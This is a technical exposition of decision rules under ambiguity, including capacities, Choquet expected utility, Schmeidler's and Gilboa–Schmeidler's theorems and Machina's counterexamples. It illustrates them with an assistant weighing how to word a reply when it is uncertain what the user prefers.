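Replacing a credal set with a capacity can lose information, even when the capacity is convex. Suppose the assistant has no records, only a former colleague's reliable remark that the user is at least as likely to want a formal reply as a friendly one. The credal set then contains every distribution with *p*₂ ≥ *p*₃, where *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the probabilities of hypotheses 2 and 3.

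Each single hypothesis has a lower probability of 0, as do {1, 3} and {2, 3}, but {1, 2} has a lower probability of 1/2 because *p*₃ can't exceed 1/2. These values form a belief function with a mass of 1/2 on {1, 2} and 1/2 on Ω. But its core is the set of all distributions with *p*₃ ≤ 1/2. That includes (1/2, 0, 1/2), which contradicts the colleague's remark by making a friendly reply more likely than a formal one. No other capacity does better, because a capacity whose core includes the whole credal set can't have higher values than these, and lower values can only enlarge the core.

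The loss affects what the assistant should do. With the utilities of the letter example, the expected utility of the formal reply minus that of the friendly one is

(10*p*₂ + 2*p*₃) − (2*p*₂ + 10*p*₃) = 8(*p*₂ − *p*₃),

which is never negative in the credal set. Under (1/2, 0, 1/2), though, formal scores 1 and friendly 5. An assistant that had kept only the capacity would no longer know that formal is at least as good.

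A capacity sets a bound on each event separately, while the colleague's remark compares two events. The statistician Peter Walley's theory keeps such comparisons by setting bounds on all kinds of bets. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains, the basic quantity is the most a person would pay for a bet, and lower probabilities are the special case of bets that pay either 1 or 0. For example, one bet wins 1 if the user wants a formal reply and loses 1 if she wants a friendly one. Its lowest expected value is 0 over the credal set but −1/2 over the core, so its price preserves the colleague's comparison.

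Even a full list of these prices can fit more than one credal set. Suppose we had the original records and also knew that the user is perfectly consistent, so the unexplained two thirds of cases are either all formal or all friendly. Then only the distributions (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (1/3, 0, 2/3) remain. Every bet still has the same lowest expected value, because that value always occurred at one of these two distributions. A rule that uses only the lowest value would treat the two sets the same, but a rule that selects the acts that are best under some distribution might not.

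Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part II*, describe a representation from which the credal set can be recovered exactly. It assigns each event a function listing the event's probability under every member of the set, rather than a single number. This requires storing the whole set.

### Belief, or belief mixed with attitude?

The numbers for the letter came from the records. Economists usually start instead with a person's preferences among acts and derive the numbers that would explain them, as Savage and Schmeidler did. In Schmeidler's theory the numbers form a capacity, which the person uses to average utilities (a rule called Choquet expected utility). A value of 0 for "formal" might then mean that the person has no evidence for it, or that she has some but dislikes betting on unknown odds.

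Chau and colleagues interpret the numbers as beliefs, with the lower probability being the least credence a person assigns to an event and the upper probability the most. Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Aggregate then evaluate*, use weights that combine a person's beliefs with her attitude to ambiguity. In their version of Ellsberg's urn, her weights for the two unknown colours add up to less than 2/3 if she is averse to ambiguity and may add up to more if she likes it. Two people with the same evidence and beliefs can therefore have different capacities.

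Nehring criticises attempts to infer ambiguity from choices, which he calls the "taste-based approach". He argues that a theorem representing someone's choices with a set of weights redescribes the choices without explaining them, and that the weights may overstate or understate the ambiguity in her beliefs. His target is maxmin expected utility, which ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. But both errors can also occur with capacities, as some invented numbers for the letter show.

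Suppose a survey has established that each of three hypotheses has probability exactly 1/3. The assistant is pessimistic about risk and weights each event by the square of its probability. Each hypothesis then gets 1/9 and each pair 4/9, which gives a convex capacity with a gap of 2/9 for each pair. Someone who took these weights for beliefs would conclude that the assistant lacked evidence, even though the case involves no ambiguity.

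An example of the opposite error uses the original records, where the split between formal and friendly is completely unknown. The assistant now values each act at three quarters of its lowest expected utility plus one quarter of its highest. A bet that pays 1 if the user wants a formal reply is worth 3/4 · 0 + 1/4 · 2/3 = 1/6, and so is a bet on friendly. A bet on "brief or formal" is worth 3/4 · 1/3 + 1/4 · 1 = 1/2.

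These are the same values as for the assistant that had found the old letters, knew that each kind made up at least a sixth of cases, and looked only at the lowest expected utility. The two assistants would make the same choice between any acts, because expected utility is linear in λ along the credal set. Moving a quarter of the way from the worst end towards the best therefore gives the same result as taking the worst point of the narrower set. If the first assistant gave equal weight to the lowest and highest values, its capacity would become additive, with 1/3 for each hypothesis, and it would appear to believe in the even split.

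One reply is that a person's beliefs are just whatever explains her choices, so there is no hidden fact that the capacity could misrepresent. Nehring thinks this leaves the choice of explanation arbitrary. For example, a wide credal set with some optimism explains the two assistants' choices exactly as well as a narrow one without it. He prefers to specify beliefs separately from choices. A person then judges one act at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution she considers reasonable. If neither act meets this condition, her beliefs alone do not determine which she chooses.

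An assistant's designer can follow this advice more easily than an economist observing strangers can. If the capacity comes from the records, the 0 for "formal" describes the evidence, and the designer decides separately how cautiously the assistant should act on it. The same records also give "formal" an upper probability of 2/3. The records probably won't settle the capacity entirely, though. Nehring points out that hunches and common sense usually make people's beliefs much more specific than their data. An assistant that knows how business letters usually sound might reasonably exclude some values of λ, and someone has to judge how many.

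### How many numbers a capacity needs

With *n* hypotheses there are 2ⁿ events. The values for ∅ and Ω are fixed, so specifying a capacity takes 2ⁿ − 2 numbers, compared with *n* − 1 for a probability distribution. That is 6 numbers in the letter example and more than a million with 20 hypotheses.

Timonin (2018), in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, discusses the problem for capacities that weigh criteria, such as the price and location of a hotel, instead of hypotheses. Small datasets usually leave many capacities that fit equally well. A common remedy is to use a k-additive capacity, which has no mass on any event with more than *k* hypotheses. Miranda and colleagues describe these as a nested series that runs from ordinary probabilities, at *k* = 1, to capacities in full generality, at *k* = *n*. Since the masses must add up to 1, the number of free values is

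C(*n*, 1) + C(*n*, 2) + … + C(*n*, *k*) − 1,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of events with exactly *i* hypotheses.

| Hypotheses | Probability distribution | Capacity with *k* = 2 | Any capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 54 | 1,022 |
| 20 | 19 | 209 | 1,048,574 |

With *k* = 2, a capacity can put mass on a pair of hypotheses that the evidence fails to separate, but not on a group of three. The letter's capacity qualifies, because its masses are on {1} and {2, 3}. Once the assistant divides "friendly" into "chatty" and "warm", the mass of 2/3 is on a group of three and the capacity no longer qualifies, although the evidence is the same. Timonin also remarks that the simplification is not always possible.

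The case *k* = 2 suits reward learning badly, because a learner without a prior puts all its mass on the feasible set, which may have thousands of members, or infinitely many. That capacity is as far from *k* = 2 as possible, but it is easy to describe by listing the constraints that the feedback imposes and putting a mass of 1 on the set of reward functions that satisfy them.

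## Choquet expected utility

To compare replies, the assistant needs a rule that combines their utilities with the capacity. Multiplying each utility by the capacity of the event that yields it and adding the results, as one does with probabilities, can rank a better reply below a worse one. The plain reply has a utility of 1 under hypothesis 1 and 4 under the other two, so its sum is 1 · 1/3 + 4 · 2/3 = 3. If the assistant improves the reply slightly for a user who wants a friendly one, raising 4 to 4.01, hypotheses 2 and 3 yield different utilities and count separately. Each has a capacity of 0, so the sum falls to 1/3 even though the reply has improved.

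Choquet's way of averaging avoids this by applying the capacity to improvements over the worst case. Schmeidler's rule, Choquet expected utility, chooses the act with the highest such average.

### The procedure

The calculation for an act has three steps:

1. List the utilities the act can yield, from worst to best.
2. Start with the worst one, which the act yields at the very least.
3. For each step up to the next utility, add the size of the step multiplied by the capacity of the event in which the act yields at least that much.

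Write *u*₁ < … < *u*ₙ for the utilities and *A*ᵢ for the event in which the act *f* yields at least *u*ᵢ. The result is the Choquet integral, which Chu and Halpern write as

C(*f*) = *u*₁ + Σ (*u*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ₋₁) · ν(*A*ᵢ), summed over *i* from 2 to *n*.

The formal reply can yield 0, 2 or 10. It yields at least 2 if the user wants a formal or a friendly reply, and this event has a capacity of 2/3. It yields 10 only if she wants a formal reply, which has a capacity of 0. Its value is therefore 0 + 2 · 2/3 + 8 · 0 = 1.33. The same calculation gives the values of the other replies.

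| Reply | Worst utility | Improvements | Choquet value | Value with the even split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | 0 | 10 · 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Formal | 0 | 2 · 2/3 + 8 · 0 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Friendly | 0 | 2 · 2/3 + 8 · 0 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Plain | 1 | 3 · 2/3 | 3 | 3 |

The assistant should now send a brief reply, whereas the even split favoured a formal or friendly one. The brief and plain replies keep their old values because those values depend only on events whose probabilities are known from the records. The formal and friendly replies lose the part of their value that came from guessing the split.

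New evidence can restore that part. If the assistant learns that at least a share *t* of all cases call for a formal reply and at least as many for a friendly one, each of those replies is worth 1.33 + 8*t*. The old letters, with *t* = 1/6, raise their value to 2.67, still less than that of the brief reply. They equal the brief reply at *t* = 1/4 and return to 4 at *t* = 1/3, where the split is known to be even.

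One can also write the integral as a weighted average in which the weights depend on the act. The weight of a hypothesis is the capacity of doing at least as well as under that hypothesis, minus the capacity of doing better. For the formal reply, hypotheses 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 1/3, 0 and 2/3, as though the user wanted a friendly reply in every unexplained case. For the friendly reply the weights are 1/3, 2/3 and 0, as though she always wanted a formal one. (With a convex capacity such as this one, the Choquet value is always the lowest expected utility in the core.)

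Van Oosten and Wang describe the calculation as turning each act into a single probability distribution over results, then taking that distribution's expected utility. Both the formal and the friendly reply become a lottery with a 1/3 chance of 0 and a 2/3 chance of 2. In their own, more general model, the second step can use a different rule for known risks.

Timonin cites the result that some familiar rules are Choquet integrals with capacities that take only the values 0 and 1. An assistant that knows nothing gives 0 to every event except Ω, so each act is worth its worst utility and the plain reply ranks first with 1. If every event except ∅ gets 1, each act is worth its best utility, and the other three replies tie for first at 10. If single hypotheses get 0 and pairs get 1, each act is worth its middle utility, and the plain reply ranks first with 4.

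To order an act's utilities under different hypotheses, the assistant has to assume that they share a common scale. Timonin regards this assumption as strong and rarely justified in practice, and it is especially doubtful when the uncertainty is about the utility function itself.

### Hedging and comonotonic acts

Suppose the assistant could write a letter halfway between formal and friendly, whose utility under each hypothesis is the average of theirs. Its utilities are then 0, 6 and 6, and its Choquet value is 6 · 2/3 = 4. This is three times the value of either formal or friendly, and more than the value of brief. Under expected utility, an average of two equally good acts is exactly as good as each of them.

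The gain comes from hedging, because the formal letter does well where the friendly one does badly, and averaging them removes the dependence on the unknown split. (Whether tossing a coin between the letters has the same effect depends on whether the assistant evaluates the coin or the ambiguity first.) Schmeidler called a preference for such averages uncertainty aversion, and in his theory a person has it exactly when her capacity is convex.

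Acts can't hedge each other if they rise and fall together across hypotheses. Two acts *f* and *g* are comonotonic if there are no two hypotheses *s* and *t* with *f*(*s*) > *f*(*t*) and *g*(*t*) > *g*(*s*). Formal and friendly are not comonotonic, since they order hypotheses 2 and 3 in opposite ways. Formal and plain are, because both do worst under hypothesis 1 and plain does equally well under the other two.

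The Choquet integral behaves like an ordinary average for comonotonic acts. A letter halfway between formal and plain has utilities of 0.5, 7 and 3. Its Choquet value is 0.5 + 2.5 · 2/3 + 4 · 0 = 2.17, which is the average of the formal and plain letters' values, 1.33 and 3. This holds because one ordering of the hypotheses from best to worst fits both letters, so the same weights apply to both.

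An act that yields the same utility under every hypothesis is comonotonic with every other act. But two acts that are each comonotonic with a third need not be comonotonic with each other. For example, plain is comonotonic with both formal and friendly, which are not comonotonic with each other.

### Schmeidler's theorem

Savage derived expected utility from conditions on a person's preferences, and Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, did the same for the Choquet rule. In his theory, the consequences of acts may be lotteries with known odds, so acts can be mixed. In each state, the mixture α*f* + (1 − α)*h* gives the consequence of *f* with probability α and that of *h* with probability 1 − α. Its utility in that state is the average of the two consequences' utilities, weighted by these probabilities.

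The usual independence axiom requires that if a person prefers *f* to *g*, she also prefers α*f* + (1 − α)*h* to α*g* + (1 − α)*h*, for any act *h* and any α strictly between 0 and 1. Schmeidler's comonotonic independence requires this only when *f*, *g* and *h* are all comonotonic with one another.

His theorem concerns a person who can rank all acts consistently and isn't indifferent among all of them. If her preferences are continuous and satisfy comonotonic independence, and she never prefers an act that is worse in every state, then she ranks acts by their Choquet integrals. Her preferences determine the capacity uniquely.

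Ellsberg's urn shows why the full axiom is too strong for someone averse to ambiguity. Write each bet as its utilities for red, black and yellow, and use the capacity that gives 1/3 to red, 0 to black, 0 to yellow and 2/3 to "black or yellow". A bet on red, (1, 0, 0), is worth 1/3, and a bet on black, (0, 1, 0), is worth 0. Now mix each of them equally with a bet on yellow, (0, 0, 1):

- Red with yellow is (1/2, 0, 1/2), worth 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/6.
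- Black with yellow is (0, 1/2, 1/2), worth 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/3.

The order has reversed, which violates full independence but not comonotonic independence. The bets on yellow and black are not comonotonic, because yellow wins where black loses. Adding yellow hedges the bet on black but makes the chance of winning the bet on red uncertain.

The weaker axiom does apply if *f* is the bet on "black or yellow", *g* is a sure utility of 1/2 and *h* is the bet on black. Here *f* is worth 2/3, so the person prefers it to *g*. Mixing *f* equally with *h* gives (0, 1, 1/2), worth 1/3, and mixing *g* equally with *h* gives (1/4, 3/4, 1/4), worth 1/4. The person still prefers the mixture with *f*, and the gap in value halves, just as it would under expected utility.

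The integral follows from the axiom in a few steps if we leave out technicalities. All acts that fit one ordering of the hypotheses, say 2 best, then 3, then 1, are comonotonic. The full independence axiom therefore holds among them, and the standard argument for expected utility gives fixed weights *w*₂, *w*₃ and *w*₁ that add up to 1. Each of the six possible orderings has its own weights. Sure utilities fit every ordering, so they provide a common scale, on which the value of any act is the sure utility that the person finds equally good.

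We define ν(*A*) as the value of a bet that yields 1 if *A* is true and 0 otherwise. The bets on {2} and on {2, 3} both fit the chosen ordering, so ν({2}) = *w*₂ and ν({2, 3}) = *w*₂ + *w*₃. Therefore *w*₃ = ν({2, 3}) − ν({2}) and *w*₁ = 1 − ν({2, 3}), which are the weights of the Choquet integral. A bet has the same value whichever ordering we use to calculate it, so a single capacity ν gives the weights for all six orderings. ν(*A*) never falls as *A* grows, because the person never prefers a bet that wins in fewer cases.

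The proof relies on lotteries with known odds, which Savage's theory does not assume. Itzhak Gilboa derived a version of the theorem without them. An assistant's designer has less reason to avoid known odds, since the utilities in the letter example are already defined using coin tosses.

A person who satisfies comonotonic independence can be pessimistic or optimistic, because a capacity can give events too little weight or too much. Wakker (1990), in *Characterizing Optimism and Pessimism Directly through Comonotonicity*, states pessimism as a condition of the same kind. If a pessimist prefers *f* to *g*, and *g* is comonotonic with *h*, then she must not prefer the mixture of *g* and *h* to the same mixture of *f* and *h*. She may therefore prefer *f* more strongly when *h* hedges it. In the urn, the preference reversed because yellow hedged the worse bet, so the person's choices there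 are compatible with pessimism.

### Distorted probabilities

A person can also use non-additive weights when she knows all the probabilities. The simplest way is to set ν(*A*) = φ(*p*(*A*)), where *p* is a probability distribution and φ is a distortion function that increases from φ(0) = 0 to φ(1) = 1. The Choquet integral then becomes rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (De Giorgi and Mahmoud, 2016) calls a person weakly pessimistic if φ(*p*(*A*)) is never greater than *p*(*A*). She gives full weight to the worst result and weights each improvement on it by no more than the probability of getting it.

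The theory accounts for a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Under expected utility, with the utility of nothing set at 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and the second implies the opposite.

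Suppose instead that φ(*p*) = *p*², and that the utilities of $1 million and $5 million are 1 and 2. The sure million is worth 1, and the gamble is worth 0.99² · 1 + 0.1² · 1 = 0.990. The 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.1² · 2 = 0.020, and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² = 0.012. The person makes both of the usual choices, because raising the probability of winning from 99% to 100% adds more weight than raising it from 10% to 11%.

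The philosopher Lara Buchak defended a rule of the same form, risk-weighted expected utility, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her view, a rational person may decide for herself how much the worse possibilities should count against the better ones, as well as how good and how likely each result is.

In the earlier survey example, where each hypothesis had a known probability of 1/3, an assistant with φ(*p*) = *p*² would value brief at 1.11, formal and friendly at 1.78 and plain at 2.33, so it would send the plain reply. The capacity taken from the incomplete records led to the brief reply instead. Pessimism about risk reduces the weight of the known 1/3 chance to 1/9, while the capacity from the records keeps it at 1/3 and discounts only the unknown split.

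Distorting a single probability distribution can't produce Ellsberg's choices. Because φ is increasing, it ranks bets on events in the same order as the probabilities do, so those choices contradict each other as they did under expected utility. The capacity in the letter example has the same pattern of values as the one for the urn, so no distortion of any probability distribution can produce it. A designer who applies a pessimistic φ to the even split therefore makes the assistant cautious about risk but doesn't represent the gap in the records.

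### Neo-additive capacities

Specifying a capacity for many hypotheses takes an impractical number of values. Neo-additive capacities, which Alain Chateauneuf and colleagues introduced in 2007, need only a probability distribution and two further numbers. ("Neo" stands for "non-extreme outcome".) For every event *A* other than ∅ and Ω,

ν(*A*) = (1 − γ − δ) · *p*(*A*) + δ,

where γ and δ are at least 0 and add up to at most 1. Putting this into the Choquet integral gives a simple formula:

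value = γ · (worst utility) + (1 − γ − δ) · (expected utility) + δ · (best utility).

γ measures pessimism, δ measures optimism, and 1 − γ − δ is the weight on the probability estimate. With 20 hypotheses, this takes 21 numbers to specify.

Suppose the assistant starts from the even split and is purely pessimistic, so δ = 0. We can then read γ as an ambiguity weight that measures how much the assistant distrusts its estimate. Formal, friendly and brief all have a worst utility of 0, so formal and friendly are each worth 4(1 − γ) and brief is worth 3.33(1 − γ). Plain has a worst utility of 1, so it is worth 3(1 − γ) + γ = 3 − 2γ.

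| Ambiguity weight γ | Brief | Formal or friendly | Plain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.33 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 1 | 1.5 |

The formal and friendly replies are best as long as 4 − 4γ > 3 − 2γ, which means γ < 1/2. Above 1/2, the assistant should send the plain reply. With optimism δ included, the formal and friendly replies remain best as long as γ < (1 + 5δ)/2, so even δ = 0.1 raises the switching point from 0.5 to 0.75. The effect is large because the formal and friendly replies can yield 10, while the plain reply yields at most 4.

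Brief was best with the capacity taken directly from the records, but it is never best with the neo-additive capacity. At γ = 0.5, the neo-additive capacity gives {1} a value of only 1/6, although the records show that the user wants a brief reply in a third of cases. The formula discounts the whole estimate, including the part with good evidence behind it. This suits an assistant that has some reason to doubt the records as a whole, for instance because they might belong to another user. It is less suitable when the designer knows exactly which part of the records is missing.

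For non-extreme events, a neo-additive capacity increases with *p*, so it too is a distorted probability and can't produce Ellsberg's choices. If *p* assigns equal probability to each hypothesis, the capacity also depends on how one lists the hypotheses.

### Machina's counterexamples

The Choquet rule keeps only part of the sure-thing principle. If two acts share their worst results, or their best results, under the same hypotheses, this common tail contributes the same amount to both Choquet integrals. Changing the shared results therefore can't affect which act is better, as long as they remain the worst or the best. Economists call this property tail-separability. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Rank-Dependence Axioms* (Machina, 2009) argues that it leads to the same kind of trouble as the full principle.

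His reflection example uses an urn with 100 balls. Fifty carry the number 1 or 2 and the other fifty carry 3 or 4, both in unknown proportions. These are four bets on the number of a ball drawn at random, with payoffs in thousands of dollars:

| Bet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

If we treat the payoffs as utilities, the Choquet values are:

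- A: 4 · ν({1, 2, 3}) + 4 · ν({2})
- B: 4 · ν({1, 2, 3}) + 4 · ν({3})
- C: 4 · ν({2, 3, 4}) + 4 · ν({2})
- D: 4 · ν({2, 3, 4}) + 4 · ν({3})

A is better than B exactly when ν({2}) is greater than ν({3}), and the same condition makes C better than D. D is A in reverse order, and the person knows nothing that distinguishes one end of the urn from the other, so A and D should be equally good, as should B and C. If A were better than B, then C would be better than D, which would make A better than itself. A similar contradiction follows if B is better than A. The Choquet rule therefore requires indifference between all four bets, whatever the person's attitude to ambiguity.

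Most people aren't indifferent. *Betting on Machina's reflection example* reports an experiment in which over 70% of subjects violated tail-separability. According to *Machina's Reflection Example and VEU Preferences* (Siniscalchi, 2008), the common pattern is to prefer B to A and C to D. Both unknown splits matter with A, but only the split between 3 and 4 matters with B, because B pays $4,000 whether the draw is a 1 or a 2. Siniscalchi interprets the pattern as a wish to depend on as few sources of ambiguity as possible.

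There is also a reason to prefer A. Let *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the probabilities of drawing a 2 and a 3, each somewhere between 0 and 1/2. The expected payoff of A is 2 + 4*p*₂ + 4*p*₃ and that of B is 2 + 8*p*₃, in thousands of dollars. Both range from 2 to 6, but A reaches an extreme only if *p*₂ and *p*₃ are both 0 or both 1/2. Someone who likes to spread her exposure across the two unknown probabilities could reasonably choose A. So there are sensible reasons for a strict preference in either direction, but the Choquet rule allows neither.

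The bets could also represent replies to a letter, with the payoffs as each reply's utilities under four hypotheses about the human's preferences. Suppose that, in the records, hypotheses 1 and 2 together cover half of all cases, and hypotheses 3 and 4 cover the other half. An assistant using the Choquet rule could not then distinguish a reply with one gap in its support from a reply with two.

Machina's other 2009 example has an urn with 101 balls, 50 of them marked 1 or 2 and 51 marked 3 or 4. The payoffs are again in thousands of dollars:

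| Bet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| F | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| G | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| H | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Under the Choquet rule, E exceeds F by 4 · (ν({1, 2}) − ν({1, 3})), and G exceeds H by the same amount, so anyone who prefers E to F must prefer G to H. Machina thinks an ambiguity-averse person might prefer E to F but H to G. If we split each group of balls evenly, the extra ball makes F's expected payoff about $20 higher than E's, and H's higher than G's by the same amount. Choosing F over E means giving up known odds for the $20, while choosing H over G gives up no known odds.

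This example is less convincing than the reflection example. G and H are both ambiguous, but H is much more so. Depending on the unknown proportions, the expected payoff of G can fall to $3,960 and that of H to $1,980. A person averse to ambiguity could well choose E and G, which the Choquet rule permits.

In 2014 Machina added a problem with a slightly bent coin and an urn holding two balls, each black or white. Two bets both lose $8,000 on tails and black. The first wins $8,000 on heads and black, and the second wins $8,000 on tails and white. Since the coin is almost fair, it seems reasonable to prefer the first bet, which depends on the coin, to the second, which depends on the colour. But the person knows neither which way the coin is bent nor which colour is more likely, so she has no information that distinguishes the two winning events. They should therefore have equal capacities,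 which makes the bets equally good under the Choquet rule.

### Replies to the counterexamples

Some economists have replied with more flexible rules. Siniscalchi's rule subtracts a penalty for each source of ambiguity from an ordinary expected utility. In the reflection example, the sources are the split between 1 and 2 and the split between 3 and 4. An act's exposure *x* to a source is a quarter of the difference between the act's utilities on that source's two numbers, and one possible penalty is ½(√(1 + |*x*|) − 1).

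If $4,000 has a utility of 2 and $8,000 a utility of 4, all four bets have an expected utility of 2. A has an absolute exposure of 1/2 to each source and loses 0.22 in total. B has an exposure of 1 to a single source and loses 0.21, so B is preferred. Because of the square root, more exposure to the same source adds less to the penalty than equal exposure to a new one. A penalty that grows faster than exposure would favour A, and one proportional to exposure would give indifference between A and B.

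Dillenberger and Segal (2015), in *Recursive Ambiguity and Machina's Examples*, treat an ambiguous bet as a two-stage lottery in which chance picks the urn's composition and then the ball. The person uses a non-expected-utility rule for known risks to find the sure amount she considers as good as each possible composition, then applies the same rule to the lottery over those amounts. Dillenberger and Segal use a rule that gives extra weight to disappointing results. With one setting of it, they obtain a strict preference in every example where Machina expects one, though in one of them the preference is the opposite of what he predicts.

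An urn contains one red ball and two others, each either black or white. Let *C* be the sure amount that a person values as much as a fair coin toss between $100 and nothing. One bet pays $100 on red, nothing on black and *C* on white. The other pays nothing on red, *C* on black and $100 on white. Machina expects ambiguity-averse people to prefer the second bet, but the Choquet rule requires them to be indifferent.

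*Ambiguity Aversion With Three Outcomes Comment* points out that if we replace *C* with the coin toss, the two bets are the same for every composition of the urn. If white has probability *w*, the first bet wins $100 with probability 1/3 + *w*/2. The second wins with probability *w* + (2/3 − *w*)/2, which is also 1/3 + *w*/2. A person who strictly prefers one of the original bets may therefore be treating *C* differently from the coin toss it stands for, and that difference need not involve ambiguity.

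This reply doesn't help with the reflection example, where the payoffs are fixed sums of money. Switching to another standard rule may not help either. According to Dillenberger and Segal, Aurélien Baillon and colleagues found in 2011 that Machina's examples also cause difficulties for maxmin expected utility and several other models of ambiguity aversion.

An assistant needs a reasonable rule and doesn't have to imitate people, but people's preferences can still bear on which rule is reasonable. Ellsberg's case against expected utility rested largely on people who stood by their choices after thinking them over. A designer who finds that persuasive should at least ask whether people would stand by preferring B to A once they saw the conflict with tail-separability. If they would, the argument against the sure-thing principle also counts against the Choquet rule.

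The alternatives also need more information than the Choquet rule. Siniscalchi's rule needs a baseline probability distribution and a list of the sources of ambiguity. Dillenberger and Segal's rule needs a probability for each possible composition of the urn. For the letter, that would mean a probability for each possible split between formal and friendly, which the records don't contain. The reflection example also depends on two separate unknown splits. The letter has only one, so that difficulty doesn't affect the Choquet rule's preference for brief unless the assistant discovers a second gap in what it knows about the user.

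## Worst-case, mixed and penalty rules over sets of probabilities

The assistant can also choose the brief reply without a capacity, by working directly from its credal set. This set contains the distributions that fit the records, (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), where λ is the probability that the user wants a formal reply and ranges from 0 to 2/3. For each value of λ, every reply has an ordinary expected utility.

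| Reply | Expected utility | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | 10/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Formal | 4/3 + 8λ | 1.33 | 6.67 |
| Friendly | 20/3 − 8λ | 1.33 | 6.67 |
| Plain | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Van Oosten and Wang call a rule "evaluate-then-aggregate" if the chooser first evaluates an act under each distribution and then combines the results into one number. Several well-known rules have this form and differ only in how they combine the results.

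### Maxmin expected utility

The most cautious way is to keep only the lowest result. Maxmin expected utility gives an act *f* the value

V(*f*) = min Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)), taken over all distributions *p* in the credal set,

and chooses the act with the highest value. For the letter that is the brief reply, at 3.33.

Chu and Halpern describe the rule as a hybrid of expected utility and Maximin, an older rule that ranks acts by their worst utility and uses no probabilities. Maxmin ranks acts the same way as Maximin if the credal set contains every distribution. Such a set does not reflect the known third, so maxmin picks plain, as the Choquet rule does for an assistant that knows nothing. With that set, it would pick plain even if the user had wanted a brief reply in 99 of 100 recorded cases.

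Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper that they published in a journal in 1989. Expected utility also satisfies most of these conditions, such as ranking all acts consistently, but two are distinctive.

Certainty independence is a weak form of the independence axiom. It requires a person who prefers *f* to *g* to also prefer a mixture of *f* with *h* to the same mixture of *g* with *h*, but only when *h* yields the same utility under every hypothesis and so can't hedge anything. For example, mixing the formal and plain replies equally with a sure utility of 5 raises the formal reply's value from 1.33 to 3.17 and the plain reply's from 3 to 4, so the plain reply stays ahead. Gilboa and Schmeidler find this condition easier to accept than full independence because a mixture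 with a sure thing is easier to picture.

Schmeidler had already defined uncertainty aversion, which requires that if *f* and *g* are equally good, no mixture of them is worse than either. The letter halfway between formal and friendly easily meets this condition because its expected utility is 4 under every split. De Giorgi and Mahmoud discuss the same condition as a preference for diversification, as when an investor divides her money between equally good assets.

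To see why these axioms lead to a minimum, let the value of an act be the sure utility that the person finds equally good. Certainty independence implies that adding a sure amount to an act adds the same amount to its value, and that halving its utilities halves its value. Uncertainty aversion implies that the average of two equally good acts is at least as good as each. If one act has a lower value, we can add a sure amount to it until the two are equally good, apply uncertainty aversion, and then subtract what this added to the average's value. So the value of an average is never below the average of the values, and value is therefore a concave function of the utilities.

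At each point, a concave function equals the lowest of the linear functions that touch it from above. Each linear function here is a weighted sum of the act's utilities under the hypotheses. The weights can't be negative, because improving an act never lowers its value, and they add up to 1, because an act with the same utility under every hypothesis has that utility as its value. Each set of weights is therefore a probability distribution, each weighted sum is an expected utility, and the distributions make up the credal set. As long as the person isn't indifferent among all acts, her preferences determine exactly one closed and convex credal set.

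To use the rule, a designer has to supply a credal set and utilities on a common scale. The rule's main attraction here is that the credal set can come directly from the records.

### Where maxmin and Choquet agree

For each of the four replies, the maxmin value equals the Choquet value. Schmeidler proved that the two are equal for every act if the capacity is convex and the credal set is its core.

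Take any distribution *p* in the core. We can write the expected utility of an act in the same form as its Choquet value, as the worst utility plus a sum of improvements:

*u*₁ + Σ (*u*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ₋₁) · *p*(*A*ᵢ), summed over *i* from 2 to *n*.

The Choquet value has ν(*A*ᵢ) in place of *p*(*A*ᵢ). Every *p* in the core gives each event at least the value that ν gives it, so the expected utility under *p* is at least the Choquet value.

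We still need a distribution in the core that reaches the Choquet value. We list the hypotheses from best to worst for the act and give each one a probability equal to the increase in ν when we add it to those before it. This distribution, *q*, agrees with ν on every event *A*ᵢ, so the act's expected utility under *q* equals the Choquet value. To show that *q* is in the core, we build up any event *B* by adding its hypotheses one at a time in the same order. Each hypothesis joins a subset of those before it in the full list, so by convexity it raises ν by at most its probability under *q*. Summing these increases gives ν(*B*) ≤ *q*(*B*).

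For the formal reply, *q* is (1/3, 0, 2/3), and for the friendly reply it is (1/3, 2/3, 0). These are the weights from the Choquet calculation, and they are the two ends of the credal set, where λ is 0 and 2/3.

Without these conditions, the two rules can differ. For example, the Choquet rule allows optimism. If the assistant used the upper probabilities from the records as its capacity, the formal and friendly letters would each be worth 6.67, and the letter halfway between them would be worth only 4. This ranking violates uncertainty aversion, so maxmin cannot produce it with any credal set.

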